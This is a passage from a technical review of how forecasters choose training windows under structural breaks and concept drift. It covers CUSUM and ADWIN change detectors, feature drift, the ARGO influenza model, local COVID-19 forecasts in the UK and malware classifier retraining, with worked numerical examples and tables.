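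They tested these methods on simulated series of 100 observations in which the target depended on its own last value and one predictor. The table gives each method's squared forecast error as a multiple of the error from using all the data. In the last two rows, the predictor's coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 or 2 with 25 observations left.

| Change in the coefficient | Post-break estimation | Cross-validation | Pooling |
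|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Discarding the old data works well after a large break because the break is easy to date. Pooling does best when the break is small and therefore hard to date. All three methods lose little accuracy when nothing has changed.

The result for cross-validation after the large break is partly due to the design of the test. The latest starting point allowed was observation 65 and the break came after observation 75, so every candidate window contained some data from before the break.

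Pesaran and Timmermann also put estimates of the date and size of the break into their formula for the best window. In both of these cases, this did slightly worse than discarding the data before the estimated break, because the estimates were too poor for the formula to help.

### Smoothly changing coefficients

Inoue and colleagues study regressions whose coefficients change gradually. They model each coefficient as a smooth function of t/T, the position of period t in a sample of T periods, so its change per period is proportional to 1/T. Substituting this change for g in the drift formula gives a best window proportional to T^(2/3), and they prove that the same rate holds for regression. If the same change is spread over eight times as many observations, the best window is four times as long but covers half as large a share of the sample.

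The rate alone does not give a length, because the constant in front of it depends on how fast the coefficients change. Their method estimates what it needs from the data:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, use the whole sample.
2. Otherwise, choose a preliminary window by Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation. Fit a regression on it that lets each coefficient follow a straight line over time, and read off the coefficients at the end of the line.
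3. Try a range of ordinary rolling windows, and pick the one whose forecast is closest to the forecast from those end-of-line coefficients.

Unlike Pesaran and Timmermann's theory, this allows past values of the target as predictors and forecasts several periods ahead.

Inoue and colleagues applied the method to US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014 and compared it with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth, its typical forecast error was often 1.3% to 7.7% lower. For inflation, it rarely beat the fixed window at short horizons. They note that there was less to gain for inflation because tests found mostly stable coefficients in those models but unstable ones in the output models. The method also did less well in the 2007–09 recession, possibly because of a single extreme quarter.

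They expect their method to do worse as the number of predictors grows, because it chooses one window for all the coefficients, even though some may change quickly and others slowly.

### When a break is too small to matter

Many economic series contain breaks, but allowing for them often improves forecasts little. To explain why, Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, ask how large a break must be before a forecaster should discard the earlier data.

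When the date of the break is known, the answer is one standard error of the estimated change in the forecast. For a simple average over T periods, m of them new, a forecaster should keep all the data if

D ≤ s√(1/m + 1/(T − m))

Suppose the office has a year of weekly counts with a standard deviation of 20 cases, and the mean changed twelve weeks ago. The limit is then 20 × √(1/12 + 1/40), or 6.6 cases. If the mean moved by less than that, the average of all 52 weeks is the better forecast, even though 40 of them predate the change.

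When the forecaster also has to estimate the break date, the limit rises to as much as three standard errors, which would be 20 cases here. Estimating the date too late wastes data from after the break, while estimating it too early includes data from before it. The limit is highest for breaks early in the sample and lower for recent ones.

Standard tests look for a break of any size, so with enough data they will find breaks too small to matter. Boot and Pick test whether the break is large enough to make discarding old data worthwhile. When the break date is known, their test statistic must exceed 7.00 at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 in the usual test.

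They also measure the change in the forecast instead of the change in the coefficients. If searches for "fever" are at their average level this week, a change in their coefficient hardly affects this week's forecast. Changes in two coefficients can also cancel each other out.

Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, using windows of 120 months. In models that forecast each series from its last value, a standard test found a break in 22% of the windows and theirs found one in about 10%. In models that used the last six values, the figures were 11% and 4%. Adjusting forecasts only for the breaks their test found, rather than for every break the standard test found, lowered the average squared error by about 5% in the models with one past value and 7% in those with six. These averages exclude forecasts for which neither test found a break.

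In a later version of the work, *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) report that their test also improves the method of Inoue and colleagues when it replaces the test in that method's first step.

Boot and Pick also combine the full-sample forecast with the forecast that uses only data after the estimated break. They give the full-sample forecast a weight of 1/(1 + W), where W is their test statistic, so a statistic of 4 gives it a weight of one fifth. The combined forecast is more accurate than the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates.

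### Averaging over windows

Pooling forecasts across windows doesn't require an estimate of the break. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, work out exactly when it helps. The table applies their formulas to a series of 100 periods whose mean jumped ten periods ago. Jumps are in standard deviations of the noise. Errors are in units of the noise variance and exclude the noise in the next value.

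| Jump | All 100 periods | Average over windows of 10 to 100 periods | Last 10 periods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

Averaging adds almost no error if the mean has not changed and removes about a third of the error after a large jump. The ten-period window is still far more accurate after a large jump, but a forecaster can choose it only by knowing when the jump happened. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the date from simulated data, averaging was more accurate than discarding the data before the estimated break for jumps of up to 0.75 standard deviations, but less accurate for jumps of a full standard deviation.

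Averaging across windows works because it gives recent data more weight. The last ten observations are in every window and the oldest is in only one, so an observation's weight declines gradually with age. Exponential smoothing does the same by multiplying the weight by a constant, such as 0.95, for each period of age. But the forecaster has to choose the constant, and Pesaran and Pick found that this choice mattered more than anything else in the comparison.

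Their test on real data showed a much smaller benefit. They forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices up to November 2008. Averaging had a typical error about 3% lower than discarding the data before an estimated break, and the difference was statistically significant for 40% to 45% of the indices. But its error was only 0.1% to 0.2% lower than that from using all past data. Weekly returns are nearly unpredictable, which leaves any method little room to improve on another.

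Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 economic series, most of which had breaks, and found that no model was consistently the best.

### Predicting students' moods

Psychologists face the same choice when they predict a person's mood from phone data. Someone may feel worse on sociable days during a stressful month at work, when they see mainly colleagues, but better on sociable days during a holiday with friends. Petersen, Haslbeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non‐stationary time series* that researchers often use the same window for everyone, such as the last 24 hours, although people are unlikely to change at the same rate.

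They compared 24 candidate windows. Of these, 21 had fixed lengths of 5% to 25% of the series, in steps of one percentage point. The other three were the last day, the last two days and an expanding window. They also tested three ways of using all 24 together:

- A simple average of the 24 forecasts.
- A *discrete super learner*, which at each point picks the single window with the smallest error on earlier forecasts.
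- An *ensemble super learner*, which takes a weighted average and gives more weight to windows that have forecast well.

The first test used simulated data. The target depended on four predictors whose coefficients followed a sine wave at one of 21 speeds, from no change to one full cycle over the study. Each simulated study lasted 14, 28 or 56 days with 6, 8 or 12 measurements a day, which gave 84 to 672 observations. Petersen and colleagues repeated the simulation 200 times and measured errors on the last 70% of each series.

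With least squares, the expanding window was best when the coefficients did not change, but its error rose sharply as they changed faster. The simple average and the super learners did best in most conditions. The super learners had a small advantage over the average in the 56-day studies, where they had more past errors to learn from, and in short studies with slow change, where they could pick the expanding window. The two-day window was competitive only in the 14-day studies.

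With random forests, the one-day and two-day windows were the worst in every condition. Forests need more data than four-predictor regressions, so very short windows hurt them more. The average and the discrete super learner again beat the single fixed windows.

The second test used real data from 21 university students over 28 days. The students rated their feelings several times a day on an 11-point scale, and each gave about 154 sets of answers. Petersen and colleagues used a random forest to predict negative feelings (sad, anxious, stressed, irritated) and positive ones (happy, energetic, relaxed). The predictors came from the students' phones and included time spent on particular apps and in particular places. The fixed windows ranged from 7 to 36 sets of answers. The table gives mean squared errors and each method's average rank across students, where lower is better.

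| Method | Error, negative feelings | Average rank | Error, positive feelings | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of 24 windows | 1.72 | 2.76 | 2.37 | 3.10 |
| Weighted average (ensemble super learner) | 1.75 | 3.19 | 2.37 | 3.29 |
| Last two days | 1.81 | 3.81 | 2.48 | 3.90 |
| Expanding window | 1.83 | 4.24 | 2.40 | 3.14 |
| Single best window so far (discrete super learner) | 1.84 | 4.43 | 2.70 | 4.57 |
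| Last day | 1.91 | 4.19 | 2.78 | 5.24 |
| Rolling mean of past ratings, no phone data | 2.15 | 5.38 | 2.79 | 4.76 |

For negative feelings, the simple average had an error 7% lower than picking the single best window, and for positive feelings the error was 12% lower. Picking the best of 24 windows based on a few dozen past errors probably rewards luck, much as picking the best of many predictors does. This problem did not appear in the simulation, perhaps because its series were cleaner and often longer.

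The advantage over the expanding window is less certain. It was 6% for negative feelings but only 1% for positive ones, which could easily be chance with 21 students. For one of the four students whose results the paper shows separately, the expanding window was the worst method.

The forecast from a simple average also depends on which candidate windows are included. Here, 23 of the 24 windows covered at most a quarter of a typical student's data, so the average gave much more weight to recent answers.

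For positive feelings, the one-day window was hardly better than the rolling mean, which ignored the phone data. The window held only about five sets of answers, too few for the forest to learn anything useful from the phone data.

### Why selecting predictors takes a longer window

The methods so far take the set of predictors as given. Choosing the set takes more data, because of chance correlations.

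Suppose that one of the office's forty search terms has a true correlation of 0.5 with cases, the other 39 are irrelevant, and the weeks are independent. If the office already knows which term is useful, it needs only six weeks of data to benefit from it. The term explains a quarter of the variance of cases. Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for one predictor implies that estimating the term's coefficient on v weeks adds 0.75/(v − 2) times the variance of cases to the squared error, which is less than a quarter of the variance when v is six or more.

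Suppose the office doesn't know which of the forty terms is useful. After six weeks, the largest chance correlation among the other 39 will typically be close to 0.9, far above the useful term's true correlation of 0.5. The useful term has an even chance of ranking first only after about 22 weeks. A reliable choice takes about 70 weeks, if "reliable" means a 90% chance that the useful term passes a cut-off and at most a 5% chance that any irrelevant term does.

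| True correlation of the useful term | Weeks before a known term improves the forecast | Weeks for an even chance of ranking first among 40 | Weeks for a reliable choice among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 22 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.89 | 3 | 6 | 14 |

The length of the training window depends less on the number of candidate terms than on how strongly the useful ones correlate with the target. At a correlation of 0.5, going from forty candidates to 10,000 raises the data needed for a reliable choice from 70 weeks to about 116. Halving the correlation would roughly quadruple the number of weeks. Real series need more data than the table shows, because they are autocorrelated and the useful terms are often weak.

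Fitting all the candidates together does not avoid the problem. Pesaran and Timmermann advise a minimum window of two to three times the number of coefficients. That is six to nine weeks for a model with three chosen terms, but 80 to 120 weeks for an ordinary regression on all forty candidates. LASSO can run on fewer weeks, but it still has to separate the useful terms from chance correlations.

The office therefore needs a long window just when a change has made most of its data outdated. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Adaptive Training Set Formation*, notes that the data from after a change may be too few to train a new model accurately. This shortage is a bigger problem for selecting predictors than for estimating coefficients. If terms stay relevant for longer than their coefficients stay constant, the office can select terms on a long window and estimate coefficients on a short one. But if a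 term with a correlation of 0.5 is useful for only a year, the office cannot reliably identify it in time with any window.

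## How soon an abrupt change can be detected

Most formulas for the best training window require the date of the change. A forecaster who doesn't know the date can use a *change detector*, a procedure that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. The *detection delay* is the time between the change and the alarm.

Detectors also involve a window trade-off, because a shorter window detects a lasting change sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the office rescales its weekly forecast errors to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while the model works, and raises an alarm when the average of the latest errors exceeds 0.75. If the mean error rises by one standard deviation and stays there, a four-week average passes 0.75 after about three weeks and a 16-week average after about twelve. But if the errors are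 independent, the four-week average exceeds 0.75 by chance in about 7% of weeks, compared with about 0.1% for the 16-week average. If the rise lasts only eight weeks, the 16-week average typically peaks at 0.5, so the office will probably miss it. The 28-day rule that the Tokyo researchers proposed for dating waves is at the slow, cautious end of this range.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", does not need a fixed comparison length. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. For each new observation x, the office computes the log-likelihood ratio

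ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

where f₀ is the probability density of the observations before the change and f₁ the density after it. The ratio is positive if x fits the new conditions better than the old ones. The office adds the ratios up, but resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Without the resets, Wₙ would keep falling during a long period without a change, and evidence of a later change would first have to offset that fall.

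If the errors are normally distributed with variance 1 and their mean rises from 0 to 1, ℓ(x) is x − 0.5. The sum tends to fall by 0.5 a week before the change and to rise by 0.5 a week after it. With errors of 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.6, the sum is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6 and 3.7, so a threshold of 3 triggers an alarm in the sixth week.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show that a lower alarm threshold shortens the detection delay but increases false alarms. In their example, the mean of a series rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner but also cause a false alarm at observation 112. The average delay with a threshold of 2 is about 250 observations if the sum starts from zero, so the delay of 60 was lucky.

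### The delay formula

After the change, the sum rises on average by D per observation, where D is the expected value of ℓ(x) under the new conditions. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each observation carries about the change. The sum therefore needs about b/D observations to reach the threshold. A threshold of ln γ keeps the average time between false alarms at γ or more, which gives

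delay ≈ ln γ / D

When the mean shifts by k standard deviations, D is k²/2. With one false alarm per 100 weeks, ln γ is 4.6. The formula then gives a delay of about 9 weeks for a shift of one standard deviation and about 2 weeks for a shift of two.

The theory behind the formula goes back to Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), which proposed simple detection rules that approach optimality as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he judged detectors by their worst-case delay because no detector has the shortest delay for every possible change date. *Sequential change-point detection*, a 2022 review, gives ln γ / D as the lower limit on any detector's worst-case delay, to a first approximation.

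At realistic false-alarm rates, the formula overstates the delay. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives David Siegmund's finer approximation. For a shift of one standard deviation, it implies that a threshold of 4.6 causes a false alarm only about once every 630 weeks. An office that accepts a false alarm every 100 weeks can lower the threshold to 2.85, which cuts the average delay from over 9 weeks to about 6.

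Detection takes longer when the office monitors many predictors. Suppose it runs a separate CUSUM on each of 68 independent series but still accepts only one false alarm per 100 weeks overall. Each CUSUM may then raise only one false alarm per 6,800 weeks. Since ln 6,800 is 8.8, the simple formula gives a delay of about 18 weeks for a shift of one standard deviation.

| Shift, in standard deviations | One series, simple formula | One series, finer formula | 68 series, simple formula | 68 series, finer formula |
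|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 weeks | 15 weeks | 71 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 1 | 9 weeks | 6 weeks | 18 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 2 | 2.3 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 4.3 weeks |

The detection delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the number of series. By the simple formula, halving the shift quadruples the delay, while going from one series to 68 only doubles it.

A predictor can lose its relevance without shifting the mean error. In the earlier example, "fever" stopped predicting cases and the squared forecast error rose from 0.25 to 1.25, but the errors still averaged zero. To detect this change, the office would need a CUSUM for the variance, which divides each squared error by 0.25, subtracts 2.01 and adds up the results. D is then about 1.2, so if the office accepts one false alarm per 100 weeks, detection takes about four weeks. The office's selection rule takes eight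 weeks to drop "fever" with a twelve-week window and 31 weeks with a 52-week window. The detector therefore saves a great deal of time with a long window but little with a short one. The saving with a short window may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because refitting shrinks the errors, which weakens the evidence of a change.

All these delays are measured in observations, so the office must add the reporting delay. They are also calculated as if the office knew the distribution of the errors before the change and roughly how large the change would be.

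CUSUM also assumes that the errors are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm every 200 observations raises one every 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Errors of forecasts made several weeks ahead are usually autocorrelated even when the model is good, because the same unexpected events affect successive errors. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to the errors from before the change and apply CUSUM to the residuals.

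### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", needs no knowledge of the conditions before or after the change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for data streams. It works on values between 0 and 1, such as a record of whether each prediction was wrong (1) or right (0). For each new value, it does the following:

1. Add the value to the window, which then holds n values.
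2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages.
3. If the averages differ by at least a limit ε for any split, drop the oldest data and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise keep the whole window.

The limit for each split is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The confidence parameter δ is an upper bound on the probability of a false cut at any one step. The formula contains n because ADWIN tests many splits, and more tests make a false cut more likely. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so ADWIN supplies a training window as well as an alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà also developed a faster version that uses less memory.

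With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(4n/δ) is 11.3. For the limit to be 0.3, m must be about 63, which means 67 values in the newer part and 933 in the older part. If the error rate rises by 0.3, ADWIN therefore typically needs about 67 observations from after the change. Detection can take longer, because the observed difference may by chance be smaller than 0.3. The formal guarantee of detection requires a true difference of more than twice the limit. Even if half of the 1,000 values came from after the change, the guarantee would still require a rise of slightly more than 0.3.

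ADWIN is slow partly because it makes few assumptions. If the error rate rises from 10% to 40%, a CUSUM designed for exactly those two rates would need about 22 observations to detect the change, given one false alarm per 1,000 observations. The comparison is rough because the two methods control false alarms differently.

ADWIN would be of little use to the public health office. It cannot detect any change in a window of twelve weekly values, because the averages of the two parts of the window would have to differ by at least 1.07, and averages of values between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. To detect a rise of 0.3, the office would need about 217 weeks of data, half of it from after the change. ADWIN suits streams that produce thousands of observations, such as network traffic or sensor readings.

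### Monitoring inputs or errors

The office can run a detector on the search volumes or on the forecast errors. The search volumes arrive immediately, but a detector on them will miss a change in P(Y|X) if people search for "fever" as often as before. It can also raise an alarm when only P(X) has changed and the model still works.

A detector that monitors prediction errors can pick up a change in P(Y|X), but only after the case counts arrive. It can also raise an alarm when the target has become noisier but its relation to the predictors has not changed. According to Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023), current detectors miss few changes but still raise many false alarms.

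The office could use changes in the searches as an early warning and the errors to decide whether to change the model.

### Detecting which predictor changed

An alarm based on the overall error doesn't show which predictor caused the problem. *Feature Selection for Concept Drift Detection*, by Hinder and Hammer, treats finding that predictor as a feature selection problem with time as the target. The office would train a model to predict the week from the search volumes and case counts. A series has drifted if it helps to predict the week, given some set of the other series.

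This definition covers changes in how series relate to each other as well as changes in their volumes. If searches for "fever" keep their usual distribution but no longer rise with cases, "fever" and the case counts together help to identify which week the data come from, though neither does alone. Hinder and Hammer report that a feature can become relevant or irrelevant to a prediction only if it drifts in this sense, so the office could rule out series that have not drifted. A series can also drift without becoming less useful. For example, searches may grow every year with internet use and still predict influenza as well as before.

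Selecting features can also improve the detector. Hinder and Hammer tested this on samples of 250 observations, adding up to 250 noise features. Half the samples had an abrupt change in the middle and the rest had none. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a sample with a change above one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On weather data with 250 noise features, a detector that compared all the features jointly scored 0.52. The same detector scored 0.89 when it used only the feature that helped most to identify the time. The test was easier than real monitoring because the detectors were given the location of any change.

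Another difficulty is that one change can spread to many features. In an example from Hinder and colleagues, heating a closed cylinder of gas raises both its temperature and its pressure. Temperature is *drift-inducing*, while pressure is *faithfully drifting*, because its relation to temperature stays the same. In *On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer tried to separate these two kinds of feature in simulated networks of 35 variables. The best method for finding drift-inducing features had a median score of 0.99 in the easiest setting, but only about 0.6 in the hardest, where the change affected more variables directly and the variables had more links. Separating drifting features from stable ones was also difficult, with the best median score between 0.67 and 0.79 in every setting.

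Porwik, Orczyk and Japkowicz (2025), in *Improving the performance of the feature drift detector by LASSO observation*, monitor feature importance instead. Their method, FIDD, divides the stream into chunks, fits a LASSO to each and ranks the features by coefficient size. If a feature's rank moves more than one standard deviation from its usual value, FIDD raises an alarm and the model is due for retraining. Like an error monitor, FIDD has to wait for the target values. Porwik and colleagues also define feature drift more narrowly, as a change in importance while P(Y|X) stays the same.

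In tests on artificial streams of 100,000 records with one abrupt change, FIDD raised one or two alarms, ADWIN raised one, and EDDM, an older detector that monitors errors, raised 18. A random forest retrained when FIDD raised an alarm was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than one retrained when ADWIN did. Across all types of drift, FIDD led to the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 conditions.

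With twelve weeks of data, FIDD would probably raise far more false alarms. If ranks varied normally, a stable feature's rank would fall more than one standard deviation from its mean about a third of the time. LASSO ranks can also change without drift, because "fever" and "high temperature" carry nearly the same information and noise may determine which gets the larger coefficient.

### The Window Dilemma

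In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection is itself ill-posed. A detector compares samples from two stretches of time, so its result depends on where those stretches begin and end. In their example, the mean of a series climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If the detector splits the series in the middle, it compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, neither of which describes the start or the end. If it splits near the end, it estimates the current mean well but the starting mean poorly. Either split may cause an alarm, although the mean was rising no faster there than anywhere else.

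Their second argument is that nobody can normally check an alarm, because real data do not come with a list of true changes. Researchers therefore often treat better predictions as evidence that a detector works. But a detector that raises many alarms triggers frequent retraining on recent data, which can improve predictions even if every alarm is false. A fair test must compare the detector with retraining on a fixed schedule.

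The first argument is strongest for gradual drift, which has no single date to find. An abrupt change does have a date, and the CUSUM results show that detecting it is a well-defined problem with a calculable delay, provided the forecaster can describe conditions before and after the change. For some changes in disease data, such as a new testing rule, people can also look up the date. Few abrupt changes leave such a record, so the second argument applies to them too.

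### A test on eleven data streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensor data. They paired five versions of four detectors with two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as observations arrive). The classifier restarted from scratch after each alarm. The main alternatives were random forests retrained on a schedule, using either the latest stretch of data or all the data so far. The table gives each method's median rank for accuracy across the streams.

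| Method | When it adapts | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | After every observation, with built-in detectors | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | After every observation, without detectors | 3 |
| Random forest, all data so far | On a schedule | 3 |
| Random forest, latest data only | On a schedule | 4 |
| Ten pairs of a detector and a simple classifier | At each alarm | 9 to 16 |
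| Naive Bayes with regular resets | On a schedule | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree with regular resets | On a schedule | 13 |
| Random forest trained once | Never | 14 |

On every stream except electricity prices and forest cover, nine of the 11, at least one of the two scheduled forests was more accurate than all ten detector pairs. The adaptive random forest had the best median rank, but it could learn from every observation, while the scheduled forests were updated only at scheduled retrainings. When Gower-Winter and colleagues put it on the same schedule, the better of the two scheduled forests was more accurate on all 11 streams. That comparison somewhat favors the scheduled forests, because a forecaster would not know in advance which of them to use.

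On eight streams, keeping all the data was better than keeping only the latest stretch. The exceptions were electricity prices and the two insect streams, into which researchers had deliberately introduced changes. Discarding old data therefore helped where the data were known to have changed substantially, as the bias and variance calculations would suggest.

The test is weak evidence against detectors as such, because the scheduled methods at the top of the table used random forests, while the separate detectors had to work with much simpler classifiers. Comparisons with the same classifier are fairer, and there the detectors did better. All five detector versions had a better median rank than regular resets when both used the Hoeffding tree, and two of the five did when both used naive Bayes. Gower-Winter and colleagues also used default settings throughout, and the targets were categories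 that became known without a reporting delay. Their conclusion that the type of classifier often matters more than the detector has better support than the claim that detectors are useless.

Detectors also have benefits that accuracy scores do not measure. Retraining takes computing time, and Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves retrained less often on the larger streams for that reason. Retraining also cannot repair a broken sensor or restore a data series that has stopped. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer focus on technical systems such as critical infrastructure, where human operators need to understand a change before they can act on it. In the health office, an alarm could prompt someone to ask the laboratories whether they had changed their tests. Gower-Winter and colleagues agree that detection has a purpose, but want detectors to show where and how the data changed as well as when.

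### Forecasting just after a break

Even if a forecaster detected a change immediately, they would have almost no data from the new conditions. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, studies this situation in economic forecasting. Tests for structural breaks usually find a break only long after it happened. Agencies have also revised the newest figures least, which makes a recent break harder to recognise.

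He therefore compared six methods that need no information about the break: an expanding window, rolling windows of 20 and 40 observations, two kinds of exponential weighting, and an average over many windows. In his simulations, the target depended on its own last value, and the break came at the very end of the training data. Each method then forecast the next ten periods.

The expanding window was the most accurate method in 52 of 108 settings when revisions added new information, and in 55 of 108 when they corrected measurement errors. Shortening the window after a break, as is usually advised, removes only a little of the bias here, because over those ten forecasts only about a quarter of the data in a 20-period window comes from after the break. The short window also has several times the variance of an expanding window.

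The size of the break still matters. In one set of simulations with 100 observations before the break, the 20-period window's typical error was 5.6% higher than the expanding window's when nothing changed, but 4.5% lower when the coefficient on the previous value jumped from 0.25 to 0.75. Hännikäinen considers such large jumps unlikely in economic series. They may be more common in epidemics, where a new variant or a change in testing can alter a relation severalfold.

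His results on real data support the same conclusion. For US inflation after a break in the early 1980s, the other methods' errors were 7.5% to 52.9% larger than the expanding window's. For output growth from late 2008 to early 2011, the differences were modest.

These models had only two coefficients and a fixed set of predictors. If the health office's CUSUM raises an alarm after six weeks, the office has enough new data to estimate two or perhaps three coefficients, but not enough to choose reliably among forty search terms, which took about 70 weeks in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5.

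## Selecting the predictors again as conditions change

A forecaster who expects predictors to gain and lose relevance can choose them again at regular intervals instead of waiting for a drift alarm, but each new selection is another opportunity to pick a predictor that looks useful only by luck.

### Weekly reselection for influenza

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a rival to Google Flu Trends that chose its search terms again every week. Their model is

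yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢ Xᵢₜ + εₜ

where yₜ is the CDC's share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in week t and Xᵢₜ is the search volume for term i, both on transformed scales. The first sum covers the previous 52 weeks of CDC figures, so the model can learn the yearly cycle. The second covers 100 search terms.

Each week, ARGO estimates its 153 coefficients with LASSO on the latest 104 weeks of data. Yang and colleagues wanted to set separate penalties for the past figures and the search terms, but cross-validation on so few weeks gave noisy results, so they used one penalty for both. On average, LASSO kept 14 of the 100 search terms.

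The test of ARGO covered March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each method's root mean squared error as a multiple of the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure. Every method except Flu Trends itself used a two-year rolling window.

| Method | Whole period | 2009 swine flu | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Google Flu Trends, 2014 version | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
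| Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| Last three CDC figures only | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Reselected searches without past CDC figures | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.66 |

A model using only reselected searches had less than half the error of Flu Trends, but it was barely more accurate than repeating last week's figure. A model using only the last three CDC figures did about as well. ARGO did better because it used both kinds of data, so each could offset errors from the other. When swine flu arrived outside the usual season, the past figures pulled ARGO's first estimate too low, but within a week LASSO had shifted weight to the searches. In 2012–13, when searches surged, ARGO missed the peak by one week and Flu Trends missed it by about four.

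The comparison does not separate the effect of reselecting terms from the effect of refitting coefficients, because no competing model kept the same individual terms and only re-estimated their coefficients. ARGO's list of candidate terms was also fixed for most of the test. Yang and colleagues drew up the list twice, first from data up to March 2009 and then from data up to May 2010, and LASSO selected from the second list for the next five years. The first list contained terms such as "basketball standings", which LASSO often left out.

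### Local forecasts of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom

A study of local COVID-19 cases did include a comparison with a fixed set of predictors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Short-term local predictions of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom*, forecast the growth in cases one, two and three weeks ahead in 367 local authorities. Their starting model had six Google measures of movement, vaccination coverage for two doses, and searches for eight symptoms such as cough and fever. They then updated it as follows:

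1. Try different time lags for the predictors and keep the best combination.
2. Add further symptoms one at a time from a list of 173, as long as they improve the forecasts.
3. Compare different combinations of the predictor groups, and also a naive model that assumes growth will stay the same.

At every step, they kept the model with the smallest squared error over the previous four weeks. They checked the resulting forecasts at eight dates between March and November 2021.

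The median squared error was 0.12 one week ahead and 0.37 three weeks ahead. The target is the logarithm of the growth in cases, so these errors mean the predicted growth was off by factors of about 1.4 and 1.8. The median improvement over the naive model was 21% to 35%, depending on the horizon, and the advantage persisted while the Delta variant was spreading.

The comparison model kept the predictors from the first date and only refitted their coefficients. At most of the seven later dates, it did about as well as the reselected model. At the last date, in November 2021, the reselected model had 28% to 58% less error. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reselection after several months of change, which is plausible because vaccination and new variants had changed which symptoms people had. But this is only one date out of seven, and the results for the three horizons at that date are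 not independent of each other.

The real forecasts' errors were also typically 31% to 73% higher than the errors Wang and colleagues had used to select the models. Some increase is unavoidable when a forecaster tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest past error. The many observations from the 367 areas covered only four weeks, and an event that affected the whole country could favor the same wrong symptom everywhere.

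### Malware detectors with a fixed list of features

Computer security researchers have tested the value of new features over a much longer period. Malware detectors are classifiers that label programs as harmful or harmless, and attackers keep changing their programs, so detectors become outdated. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, compared three ways of running a detector for Android apps on about 311,000 apps from 2015 to 2021:

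- Train the model once, on the first three months, and never change it.
- Retrain the model every month on the latest three months, using the 20,000 features selected at the start.
- Retrain it every month and also select a new set of 20,000 features.

Each feature records whether an app contains a specific item, such as a web address or a call to a system function. The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

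The score of the model trained once fell over time. Both retrained models kept high, nearly identical scores, and in the later years the one that kept the original features did slightly better. Yet the apps had changed a great deal. The number of distinct features seen so far grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and by the end only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app.

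The result was the same with half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other types of classifier. It also held for Windows programs in 2017 and 2018, where the score of the model that was trained only once dropped by 17% early in the second year. Chen and colleagues considered whether the new features were near-copies of those they replaced, but found almost no correlation between the two groups.

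Updating the features helped in one test, which used a detector called DroidEvolver. DroidEvolver learns from its own predictions instead of verified labels, so some of its training labels are wrong. Adding new features improved its score when it trained on these labels, but made almost no difference when it trained on correct ones.

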